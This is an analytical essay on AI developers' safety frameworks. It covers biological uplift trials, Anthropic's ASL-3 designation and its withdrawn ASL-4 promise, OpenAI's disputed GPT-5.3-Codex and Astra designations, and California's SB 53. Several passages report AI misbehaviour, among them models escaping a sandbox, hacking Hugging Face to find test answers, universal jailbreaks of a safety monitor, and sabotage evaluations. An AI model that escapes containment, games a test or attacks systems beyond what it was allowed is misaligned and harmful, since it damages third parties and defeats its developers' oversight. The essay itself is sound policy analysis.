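Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them, but the tasks proved much harder. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, but only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, which could still be important to a biosecurity official.

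The upper end of both intervals, 2.62, is just under the uplift of 2.8 that Anthropic had treated as acceptable in its planning trial. However, the laboratory trial does not clear Opus 4, because Anthropic's figure compares average marks for written plans, while the laboratory figures compare people's chances of finishing a physical task. The participants also used several companies' models, so nobody can attribute the result to any one of them.

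The participants were also quite different from the attackers in Anthropic's threat model, who have funding and up to a year. Participants had eight weeks and four hours of training in using chatbots, and they were not allowed to study the tasks at home. Two in five of those with chatbots never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. A more determined or practised user might have got more out of the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

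In other respects, the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. It supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. Yet almost everyone in both groups failed to complete the core sequence. This result is hard to reconcile with a claim that mid-2025 models had made such work easy for beginners, and the trial does not support confirming the designations.

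A second trial, published the same month, found a much larger effect on work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose a little over threefold. On one long virology test, though, people with and without chatbots scored about the same. Together, the two trials suggest that chatbots helped novices much more with answering questions than with bench work, the gap that left the 2025 tests inconclusive.

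Anthropic cited the 1.4-fold estimate in its August 2026 risk report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz was not very worried by an increase of that size, and was more concerned that AI might let people do things they could not otherwise do at all. A ratio measures this poorly. If nobody succeeds without a model and one person in 20 succeeds with it, the ratio cannot be calculated, although this may be the most dangerous case.

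### What evidence could end a designation

To withdraw a designation, a company would need to show that even a capable and persistent user gets little help from the model. A trial designed to show this would set the largest acceptable uplift in advance, and its result would be reassuring only if the whole confidence interval fell below that limit. The trial would have to be large. If 6.6% of people succeed without help, a trial needs roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, about four times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had.

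The company would also have to use the model in question, with refusals removed and with the tools an attacker might add, and quantify "significant" or "meaningful" help.

A smaller trial could be enough to confirm the designation if the effect were large, for example if many novices completed the whole sequence with a model and hardly any completed it without one. A real case in which a novice made serious progress because of a model's help would also be strong evidence.

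Companies already collect some evidence from real use. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But such cases mainly show what people attempted. Once safeguards are in place, a lack of successful attacks may mean that the model is not very useful to attackers, the safeguards are working, or few people have tried.

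Any answer is also likely to come late. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The delay matters less if the designation is confirmed, because more capable models would normally reach the threshold too. But proof that Opus 4 was below the threshold would give Anthropic very little information about Opus 5.

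### Whether a company wants to know

This gives a company little reason to pay for tests that could clear its best model. Anthropic would need the same safeguards for the next model anyway, and by the time the results arrived, few customers might still be using the old one. Anthropic says that it reserves its expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, which need closer study to decide between ASL-2 and ASL-3. A good result there could spare a cheap, widely used model the cost of the stronger safeguards. This is a reasonable way to spend a testing budget, but it means that the models most likely to be dangerous are the least likely to get the most informative test.

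A company might try to find out whether the designation is warranted because the safeguards burden honest researchers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom, as an example of medical research that involves toxins.

Exemptions relieve much of this pressure without settling the question, because important customers can get what they need while the designation stays in place for everyone else. By February 2026, Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers and had granted exemptions to a few hundred other users. It also served government staff with security clearances. It has since released some models in two versions, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with stronger safeguards on the version for general use.

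A company that confirms a designation is stating that a product it sells can, without its safeguards, help a beginner make a biological weapon. Regulators and opposing lawyers could quote that statement, and any later failure of the safeguards would look much worse. If the company instead clears the model and turns out to be wrong, it would bear the blame. It can avoid making either claim by continuing to treat the model as dangerous without saying that it is.

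Developers may also want an answer. A company that supports regulation, as Anthropic has, could argue for it more persuasively with a confirmed danger than with a possible one. Developers have also contributed to outside research through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and OpenAI. The Forum helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but no authority over its design. Shared funding suits this problem because the results are useful to every developer, and no single one has much reason to pay for them.

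Under Anthropic's current approach, its own decisions depend less on whether a model has reached the capability threshold. In the February report, the company argued that its safeguards kept the risk low whether or not its ASL-3 models had reached it. If that argument is sound, Anthropic can leave the capability question open for as long as the safeguards hold.

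## How far a designation answers a claim that a model crossed a threshold

Even if a company leaves the capability question open, critics may accuse it of letting a model cross a threshold unprotected. To prove such a crossing claim, a critic has to show that:

1. the model was over the threshold on a given date;
2. the developer's framework required certain safeguards for such a model at that time;
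3. the developer did not have those safeguards in place.

Once a developer makes a precautionary designation, a critic no longer has to prove that the model is dangerous, because the developer has already agreed to apply the safeguards a dangerous model would need. If Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard but forgotten to switch on the classifiers, it could not have excused the lapse by saying that nobody had proved the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold.

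The critic still has to establish what the framework required. This was a large part of the dispute in 2026, when critics accused OpenAI of a breach over GPT-5.3-Codex. The remaining question is whether the safeguards were in place and good enough, and the developer largely decides that for itself.

OpenAI concedes slightly less than Anthropic when it makes a precautionary designation, because its framework does not require safeguards when the company merely cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. If ChatGPT Agent had lacked a safeguard, OpenAI could have replied that it had promised more than its framework required. That reply would have been awkward, because OpenAI had announced that it was treating the launch as High "under our Preparedness Framework, activating the associated safeguards".

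A designation also covers only one threshold and starts on a particular day. Anthropic needed separate tests to answer any claim that Claude Opus 4 was over CBRN-4. The designation did not cover the weeks before the release either. Under the RSP, Anthropic should ideally finish testing within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable, and it holds the weights during that time. The policy sets conditions for storing a model as well as deploying it, so a critic could claim that Anthropic under-protected the weights in early May. The critic would have to show that the model was over the threshold, or that Anthropic already knew it could not rule this out.

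### Why OpenAI cleared o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, three months before ChatGPT Agent, and did not designate o3 as High. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in o3. The model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions related to their own specialties, and he wrote that OpenAI had "never explained" why it thought o3 gave no meaningful uplift.

OpenAI gave a partial explanation in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). It reported that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but considered this risk limited because such experts already knew a great deal. It also wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices, and that it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future.

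The distinction between experts and novices fits OpenAI's threshold, which is about novices. But none of the biology tests in the card measured how well novices did with and without o3. The model did fall short of the experts' consensus scores on tacit knowledge and laboratory protocols, which is the closest thing to a reason for clearing it. OpenAI did not say that it had cleared o3 because of these shortfalls, and they would not have been a good reason, because a model that scores below experts can still help a novice.

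Stein-Perlman was therefore mostly right about the missing explanation. OpenAI stated a conclusion about novices without showing how the scores led to it. This omission does not prove that o3 crossed the threshold or that OpenAI breached its framework, which, unlike Anthropic's, did not require the company to show how it reached its conclusion.

Comparison with later models makes o3's clearance harder to defend. ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 scored close to o3 on many tests. OpenAI used the phrase "on the cusp" both when it cleared o3 in April and when it designated GPT-5 in August.

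Perhaps OpenAI should have designated o3, or GPT-5 did not need the designation. OpenAI may also have become more cautious between the two releases. The later designations show how OpenAI was willing to treat uncertainty by the summer, so they do not establish what o3 could do in April.

If a critic proved that o3 had crossed the threshold, the next question would be what safeguards it had. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse high-risk biological requests and had added a monitor that could block its answers. Testers flagged 309 unsafe conversations in about a thousand hours of work. In a simulation, the monitor missed four of them, a recall of 98.7%. The simulation did not include attackers who changed their approach after being blocked, and OpenAI relied on human monitoring for those.

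These safeguards would weaken a claim that o3 was unprotected but would not show that OpenAI had met the High standard. Because OpenAI had found that o3 was below High, its framework did not call for a Safeguards Report, in which staff argue that the safeguards are sufficient. The card's discussion of security mentions only further investment. A critic who could prove that o3 had High capability would therefore have a fairly strong case that OpenAI had skipped a required step, and a weaker case that it had left users free to misuse the model.

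### Could the models of 2024 already have crossed?

Some researchers think models were dangerous even before o3. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argued that safety assessments were underestimating the danger. In dialogues with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), they found that the models could accurately guide users through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

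Brent and McKelvey mainly object to the assumption that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal expertise, and to past efforts to document how to construct pathogens. They argue that a language model can describe the necessary steps if those steps can be put into words. In the version of their paper that the research organisation RAND published in December 2025, they conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

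The explosives example partly weakens the argument it is meant to support, because the man succeeded without a chatbot. The more a determined person can do with written instructions alone, the less uplift a model can give. A chatbot could still help someone choose between sources or work out why a step had failed, but the dialogues did not test whether people who used one got further than people who did not. A later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested this with newer models, but its main result was inconclusive.

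Peppin and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, came close to the opposite conclusion in a review published the same month as the first version of Brent and McKelvey's paper. They found that research on AI and biological risk was at an early stage and often speculative, and concluded that the available studies did not show an immediate risk from current language models.

The review covered four studies of planning and access to information. In one, small groups of students were asked to plan an attack with chatbots. The results suggested that the models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but the study had no comparison group using only the internet. Of the three studies that did, a RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not make clear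 whether the result was statistically significant.

The review is weak evidence about the models that Brent and McKelvey used. The studies that named their models tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and others from that period or earlier. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three studies with an internet comparison, so they were not fully independent.

Peppin and colleagues were right to ask whether people do better with a model than without one. But their evidence was too old to show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had not crossed a threshold, and accurate dialogues are not enough to show that either model had. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks do not apply to Llama, because it is Meta's model.

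A later model's designation does little to answer a claim that an earlier model crossed a threshold. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic released under the ASL-3 Standard, so there is no serious dispute that the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet launched without those safeguards. A claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet crossed the threshold would depend almost entirely on what that model could do, and Claude Opus 4's designation doesn't help Anthropic answer it.

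Anthropic did make a separate claim about its older models when it announced the safeguards. It wrote that clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks was not possible for Claude Opus 4 "in the way it was for every previous model". Under the rule Anthropic adopted in October 2024, a critic could challenge that claim by showing that Anthropic lacked good grounds for clearing an older model, without proving that the model was dangerous. Brent and McKelvey's argument is more useful for this purpose, because they question whether lack of hands-on skill is a sound reason to clear a model.

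A framework can also include steps for correcting mistakes about older models. In its first RSP, from September 2023, Anthropic said it would stop offering a released model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks if it discovered that poor elicitation had hidden the model's ability to pass the tests for the next level. Version 2.2 is less specific, but it provides for preliminary assessments of existing models "as needed". A company that designates a new model could use such a provision to reconsider the previous one, especially if the two have similar scores.

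### The promise to define ASL-4

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of abandoning a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic was now treating a model as ASL-3, and its policy did not publicly define ASL-4.

Anthropic did promise to define ASL-4 tests, and the detailed version of the promise required this before "continuing training beyond when ASL-3 evaluations are triggered". That deadline would normally fall during training, well before release. Lovely suggested a later deadline, taking the promise to mean that Anthropic would not release an ASL-3 model until it had worked out what ASL-4 meant.

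It is less clear how much Anthropic had to define. The detailed passages cover dangerous capabilities and "warning sign" tests, but not safeguards. However, according to a footnote, a term such as "ASL-4" refers primarily to a set of safety measures, so a reader could reasonably think that a promise to define ASL-4 covers those measures too.

Anthropic changed the promise twice before it released Claude Opus 4.

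| RSP version | Took effect | What it says about the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Define ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign tests before training past the point where ASL-3 tests trigger |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Add capability thresholds for ASL-4 safeguards, and assess any model over an ASL-3 threshold against them before deployment |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drop the promise to define tests one level ahead, and reconsider all the thresholds whenever safeguards are upgraded |
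| 2.2 | May 2025 | Keep the arrangement in version 2.1 |

An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the safety levels worked. That revision, version 2.0, did stop using "ASL" for models and used it only for groups of safeguards. But it still included a promise to add thresholds for ASL-4, so the revision does not fully explain what happened to the original promise.

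The clearer break came on 31 March 2025, when Anthropic wrote in the changelog for version 2.1 that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define tests one level ahead. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, so the commitment would add unnecessary complexity. Lovely's article originally suggested that Anthropic had not flagged the change. Lovely later clarified that a document linked from Anthropic's version history discussed it, and a reader pointed out that the changelog did too.

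After the article appeared, Anthropic told Lovely that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic had introduced CBRN-4 in version 2.1, and an appendix to version 2.2 describes it as helping a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class state weapons programme. Lovely replied that the 2023 promise had also covered warning-sign tests, which were not in the policy. Anthropic ran tests for ASL-4 on Claude Opus 4 and published results in the system card, so by the release it had done much of what the detailed promise required. This does not establish whether it had done so before training went past the original trigger.

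Version 2.2's larger omission was the ASL-4 safeguards. It says that ASL-4 security would protect the weights against theft by state-level attackers, but it leaves the details of both security and deployment safeguards for CBRN-4 to "a future update". If Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 included these safeguards, the company had not kept it.

### Does "treating as" ASL-3 avoid the promise?

The Effective Altruism Forum reader who asked what "treating" a model as ASL-3 meant had raised the possible defence that the promise might not yet apply if Anthropic had never determined that Claude Opus 4 had reached ASL-3.

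The 2023 policy gives this defence some support. A footnote in version 1.0 explains "ASL-3 model" as shorthand for a model whose capabilities are dangerous enough to need the ASL-3 protections. If the promise applied only to models that really had such capabilities, a critic would first have to prove that Claude Opus 4 had them.

But the detailed promise depended on test results, and Anthropic had designed the tests to trigger "at slightly lower capability levels than those we are concerned about". A model could therefore trigger the tests, and with them the deadline for defining ASL-4, while still below the danger level. The lack of proof that the model was dangerous would not have answered a claim that the deadline applied.

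Nobody can be certain whether Claude Opus 4 would have triggered the 2023 tests, because Anthropic had replaced fixed tests with a broader assessment by the time it evaluated the model. The model's high score on one of the long virology tasks suggests that it might have. Under the original wording, the defence would depend on a test that Anthropic never ran in that form, not on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

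The defence is even weaker under version 2.2, which requires Anthropic to act as though a model has surpassed the threshold when the company cannot show otherwise. Anthropic therefore cannot cite its uncertainty to avoid an obligation that applies above the threshold.

The section on the follow-up check requires Anthropic to add any capability thresholds for which the upgraded safeguards would be insufficient, "in parallel with upgrading a model". Anthropic upgraded Claude Opus 4, so this obligation applied whether or not the model had crossed a threshold. This answers a defense someone could make of Anthropic, that the rule has only two stated consequences (upgrading the safeguards and checking that the model does not need the next level) and that any other obligation would still require a real crossing.

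Anthropic did not use the "treating as" argument in the replies that Lovely reported, and it did not need to. By the release on 22 May, its policy no longer contained the original promise. The policy included a threshold above CBRN-3, and Anthropic had tested the model against it. The policy required a description of the ASL-4 safeguards only before Anthropic trained or deployed a model that reached a threshold needing them. Anthropic therefore did not break the policy then in force by failing to define ASL-4.

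The complaint that Anthropic withdrew its promise to prepare for the next level is much stronger. Anthropic withdrew it about seven weeks before releasing the first model to which it would plausibly have applied. The spokesperson objected to the idea that Anthropic could update its commitments "at any time", pointing to the company's formal process for approving changes. Anthropic had also warned readers in the 2023 policy to expect revisions, but it said that most would be incremental, such as adding a new level or modifying some tests. Dropping the promise went further than either example.

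Anthropic's reason for changing its promise to define everything one level ahead was partly sound. In version 2.2, a model that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher would pass the AI R&D-4 threshold but need only ASL-3 security. Because the threshold and security numbers no longer matched, the original promise would have been confusing. Anthropic could have solved that problem by promising to describe the safeguards for CBRN-4 before it released any model under the safeguards for CBRN-3. That would have kept the promise's practical value, which was to have the next set of protections worked out before anyone urgently needed them.

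## Cybersecurity designations in 2026 and the breach claims that followed

The dispute over ASL-4 concerned a promise that Anthropic had withdrawn before its critics raised it. In 2026, critics made two claims that OpenAI had broken a framework still in force, both about cybersecurity. One began with OpenAI's own precautionary designation, and the other with an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked another company.

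### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. As in its biology designations, it cited a lack of definitive evidence, but this time it also said it could not rule out that the model reached the threshold.

The Preparedness Framework defines High cybersecurity capability as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks at scale. A model could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real attacks.

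OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill and set a pass mark. A model had to pass all three to count as High, but passing did not prove that it was High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

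The clearest improvement came on simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 8. The two models did equally well on competition-style hacking puzzles. On a set of real flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI had cleared GPT-5.2-Codex because it was not consistent enough, and only the web test measures consistency. A gap of about three points may therefore have separated the model OpenAI cleared from the one it designated.

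Other evidence was less worrying. The simulated networks had no defenders who might have interrupted an attack. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on multi-stage scenarios with more realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them. "Cannot rule out" fits these mixed results better than it fitted GPT-5's biology results.

### The complaint and OpenAI's reply

Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). For models with High cybersecurity capability, the framework calls for security, protection against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

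OpenAI had also reported weaknesses in its misuse safeguards. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking its monitor and found six universal jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that the testers' jailbreaks were not a reason to delay the release. The Midas Project focused instead on the misalignment safeguards. This made its complaint simpler, because a critic can object to a missing safeguard by showing that it was required, without having to argue about how strong it should be.

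OpenAI replied that its framework requires misalignment safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI had already written in the model's system card that it "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous on this point and would clarify it in future versions. It did not argue in its reply that the model might be below High.

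Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was clear and that OpenAI was avoiding an admission that it had not followed its plan. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. OpenAI had time to do so, since Axios had reported in December that the company was already planning for each new model to reach High.

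### What the framework says about autonomy

OpenAI discusses the question in four parts of the framework.

| Part of the framework | What it says | Whose reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from High cybersecurity capability | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model could get around OpenAI's own controls | OpenAI's |
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity capability | Require misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" | The Midas Project's |
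| Responses to long-range autonomy | Require a misalignment safeguards report for models that are High or Critical in any main category | Mostly the Midas Project's |
| Arguments that a model is safe from misalignment | The model lacks the ability to act autonomously | Partly both |

OpenAI's reading fits the safeguard's purpose. If only an autonomous model could escape OpenAI's controls, there is little reason to guard against escape by one that cannot act autonomously. The framework also calls its lists of safeguards "guidelines" and tells staff to choose measures by identifying plausible routes to harm.

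OpenAI put the words "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk, not the one that lists the safeguards. The safeguards column requires misuse safeguards "for external deployment" and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could have added a condition about autonomy to these requirements but did not.

The last row of the table suggests a way to reconcile the two columns. A lack of autonomy can be part of the evidence that a model is safe. Staff would present that evidence in a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. On this reading, OpenAI may not have needed new technical protections for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it did need to show that the model could not act autonomously. On OpenAI's reading, it needed a Safeguards Report only if the model had long-range autonomy.

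The dispute is therefore partly about the burden of proof. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because the company did not "yet have evidence" of that ability. If OpenAI had applied its precautionary rule to both, it would have had to ask whether it could rule out long-range autonomy.

OpenAI probably could not have done so with confidence. It acknowledged in the system card that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. It told Fortune that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the results of the substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

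Some evidence in OpenAI's system card also pointed towards autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model continue to make progress after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotage than earlier models. It warned that such gains may weaken arguments that a model is safe because it cannot cause harm. But Apollo had told the model to commit sabotage and used short tasks, so the result was not evidence that the model would do so unprompted or over a long period.

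The framework's definitions create a further problem for OpenAI. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a High-level threat, "e.g., a cyberattack", without human direction. One of the two ways to reach High in cybersecurity is to automate whole cyber operations, which OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out in GPT-5.3-Codex. A model that qualified this way would nearly meet the definition of long-range autonomy, which also covers deceiving people where an attack requires it. OpenAI's extra condition of long-range autonomy therefore makes a clear difference only for a model that qualifies the other way, by finding and exploiting flaws.

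There was much less disagreement about what safeguards OpenAI had. It had monitored its staff's use of Codex models for five months, and thought the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. But it reviewed activity only afterwards, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. The breach claim therefore depended almost entirely on what the framework required, and the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI may be right about what it intended, but it explained that intention only when it released the first model the rule would have applied to.

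In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee* (2025), Coggins and colleagues proposed comparing what a safety framework permits with what it claims to do. They concluded that reducing AI risk would take stronger governance than industry self-regulation. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports their concern, because OpenAI wrote and interpreted the rule it had to follow.

### What California's law adds

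The complaint could have legal consequences under SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids them from making misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek penalties, which Nolan reported could run into millions of dollars.

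The law largely lets developers choose what they promise. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described its standard as low, because a company can adopt a plan it chooses and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. A company that promises specific safeguards for any model it treats as High could therefore break the law by omitting one of them, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

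It matters which document contains the promise. OpenAI states in its newer Frontier Governance Framework that this document is its framework under the Californian law. It describes the Preparedness Framework as a separate account of its approach, which in places goes beyond what the law requires.

The newer framework divides cyber risk into tiers, the second and third of which largely repeat the definitions of High and Critical. It requires "appropriate" measures and forbids OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it does not attach misalignment safeguards to the second tier or a halt in development to the third. Outsiders would find it much harder to prove that a company had broken such requirements.

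If this document was already OpenAI's legal framework in February, breaching the Preparedness Framework would not automatically have broken the law's requirement to follow a published framework. Critics could reply that OpenAI says the two documents "together describe" its practices and refers readers to the older one for details on its decision-making. In the reply Nolan reported, OpenAI defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework and did not argue that the law applied to a different document.

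Critics could instead rely on the ban on misleading statements. In the system card, OpenAI said it was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards". If those safeguards include protection against misalignment, the statement was arguably misleading. However, OpenAI explained later in the same card how it interpreted the rule and where its monitoring fell short, so a reader of the whole card would have known what was missing.

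In February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. California does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then. The state took OpenAI to court in November, but over later events.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. They included the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how good the models were at hacking and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

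Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Nobody had told the models to attack another company.

Several safety experts argued that the models had reached Critical capability, the level at which the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Calvin and Johnston both read the definition this way. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

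A model can meet the definition in either of two ways, one of which is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The incident did not show that the models could do this, because they attacked only a few systems. Johnston also acknowledged that the flaws they used might not have included the most severe kinds.

The other way to meet the definition is to devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets, given only a general goal. This part does not mention severity, and it fits the incident better, because the models chose their own target and attacked it without human guidance. It is debatable whether their strategy was "novel" and whether the systems they broke into were "hardened". The framework also sets its thresholds for individual models, and since several took part, it is unclear whether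 any one of them could have done it alone.

The missing filters may explain the models' behavior, but they don't help OpenAI's case much, because the framework measures what a model can do with refusals removed.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about whether the models met the Critical threshold, and said it was reviewing the incident. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and not Critical, which left open whether the more capable unreleased model was Critical. OpenAI later designated a different model as Critical and called it the first at that level, which implies that it had not given any of the models in the incident that designation.

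Johnston also returned to the February complaint. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July incident had reportedly operated by themselves for days, and OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. Johnston argued that even on OpenAI's own reading, the safeguards should have been in place by then.

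This argument is strong on autonomy but less certain on whether the framework required the safeguards. It requires them for large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could say that a test is not a deployment. OpenAI later explained that it had mainly monitored internal deployments and major training runs, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. The incident therefore exposed a serious gap in OpenAI's protection, though the framework may have allowed it.

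### How the states responded

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, but the company disclosed it anyway. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, but KQED reported that this covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had asked for better incident reporting in April 2025, noting that OpenAI had declined to share security incidents in the past. After disclosing this incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

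On 4 August, a coalition of state attorneys general criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated, in a letter issued by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). California opened a formal investigation that month and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, as the state announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

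California sued OpenAI in November. The attorney general's office accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) linked the suit to the July incident. *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that the state accused the company of making deceptive safety claims.

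These accusations do not depend on whether a model met OpenAI's definition of High or Critical, because a company can endanger the public with a model below its own threshold. The framework may still matter to the claim of deception, because OpenAI published it partly to persuade the public that it was managing these risks.

### Astra and the promise to halt

Astra, another model OpenAI was developing, played no part in the incident. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. The table shows how the designation and OpenAI's response changed over the following weeks.

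| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI said about Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | No designation | Paused some advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls, and monitored all its use as an agent |
| 18 August | "May" meet Critical | Kept its largest planned training run on hold, but continued smaller runs and tests |
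| 28 August | No new designation | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Meets Critical | Declared the safeguards sufficient for release |

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

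Even so, OpenAI slowed Astra's development rather than halting it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt". The two-week pause was not the halt the framework calls for, because OpenAI described it as a response to the Hugging Face incident and it covered only some training.

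OpenAI has two reasonable defences. First, the framework's instruction to halt applies to a model with Critical capability, and in August OpenAI had said only that Astra might have it. The framework has no default for inconclusive results. Second, OpenAI added safeguards during development, as the framework requires when the company forecasts that a model will become Critical.

The other defence is based on the framework's condition for ending a halt, which is that OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish them or get anyone else's approval. OpenAI announced stricter controls at the same time as the designation, so it could argue that it had specified what it needed and had to pause only the work that did not meet those controls.

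That argument would be more convincing if OpenAI had updated its framework first. In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to do so "before reaching such a level with any model". On 18 August, it still described the revision as future work. Its September announcement set out two general requirements for a model like Astra. The safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using the model for serious cyberattacks, and they must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. These requirements come close to a Critical standard, but OpenAI published them four days after restarting the large training run.

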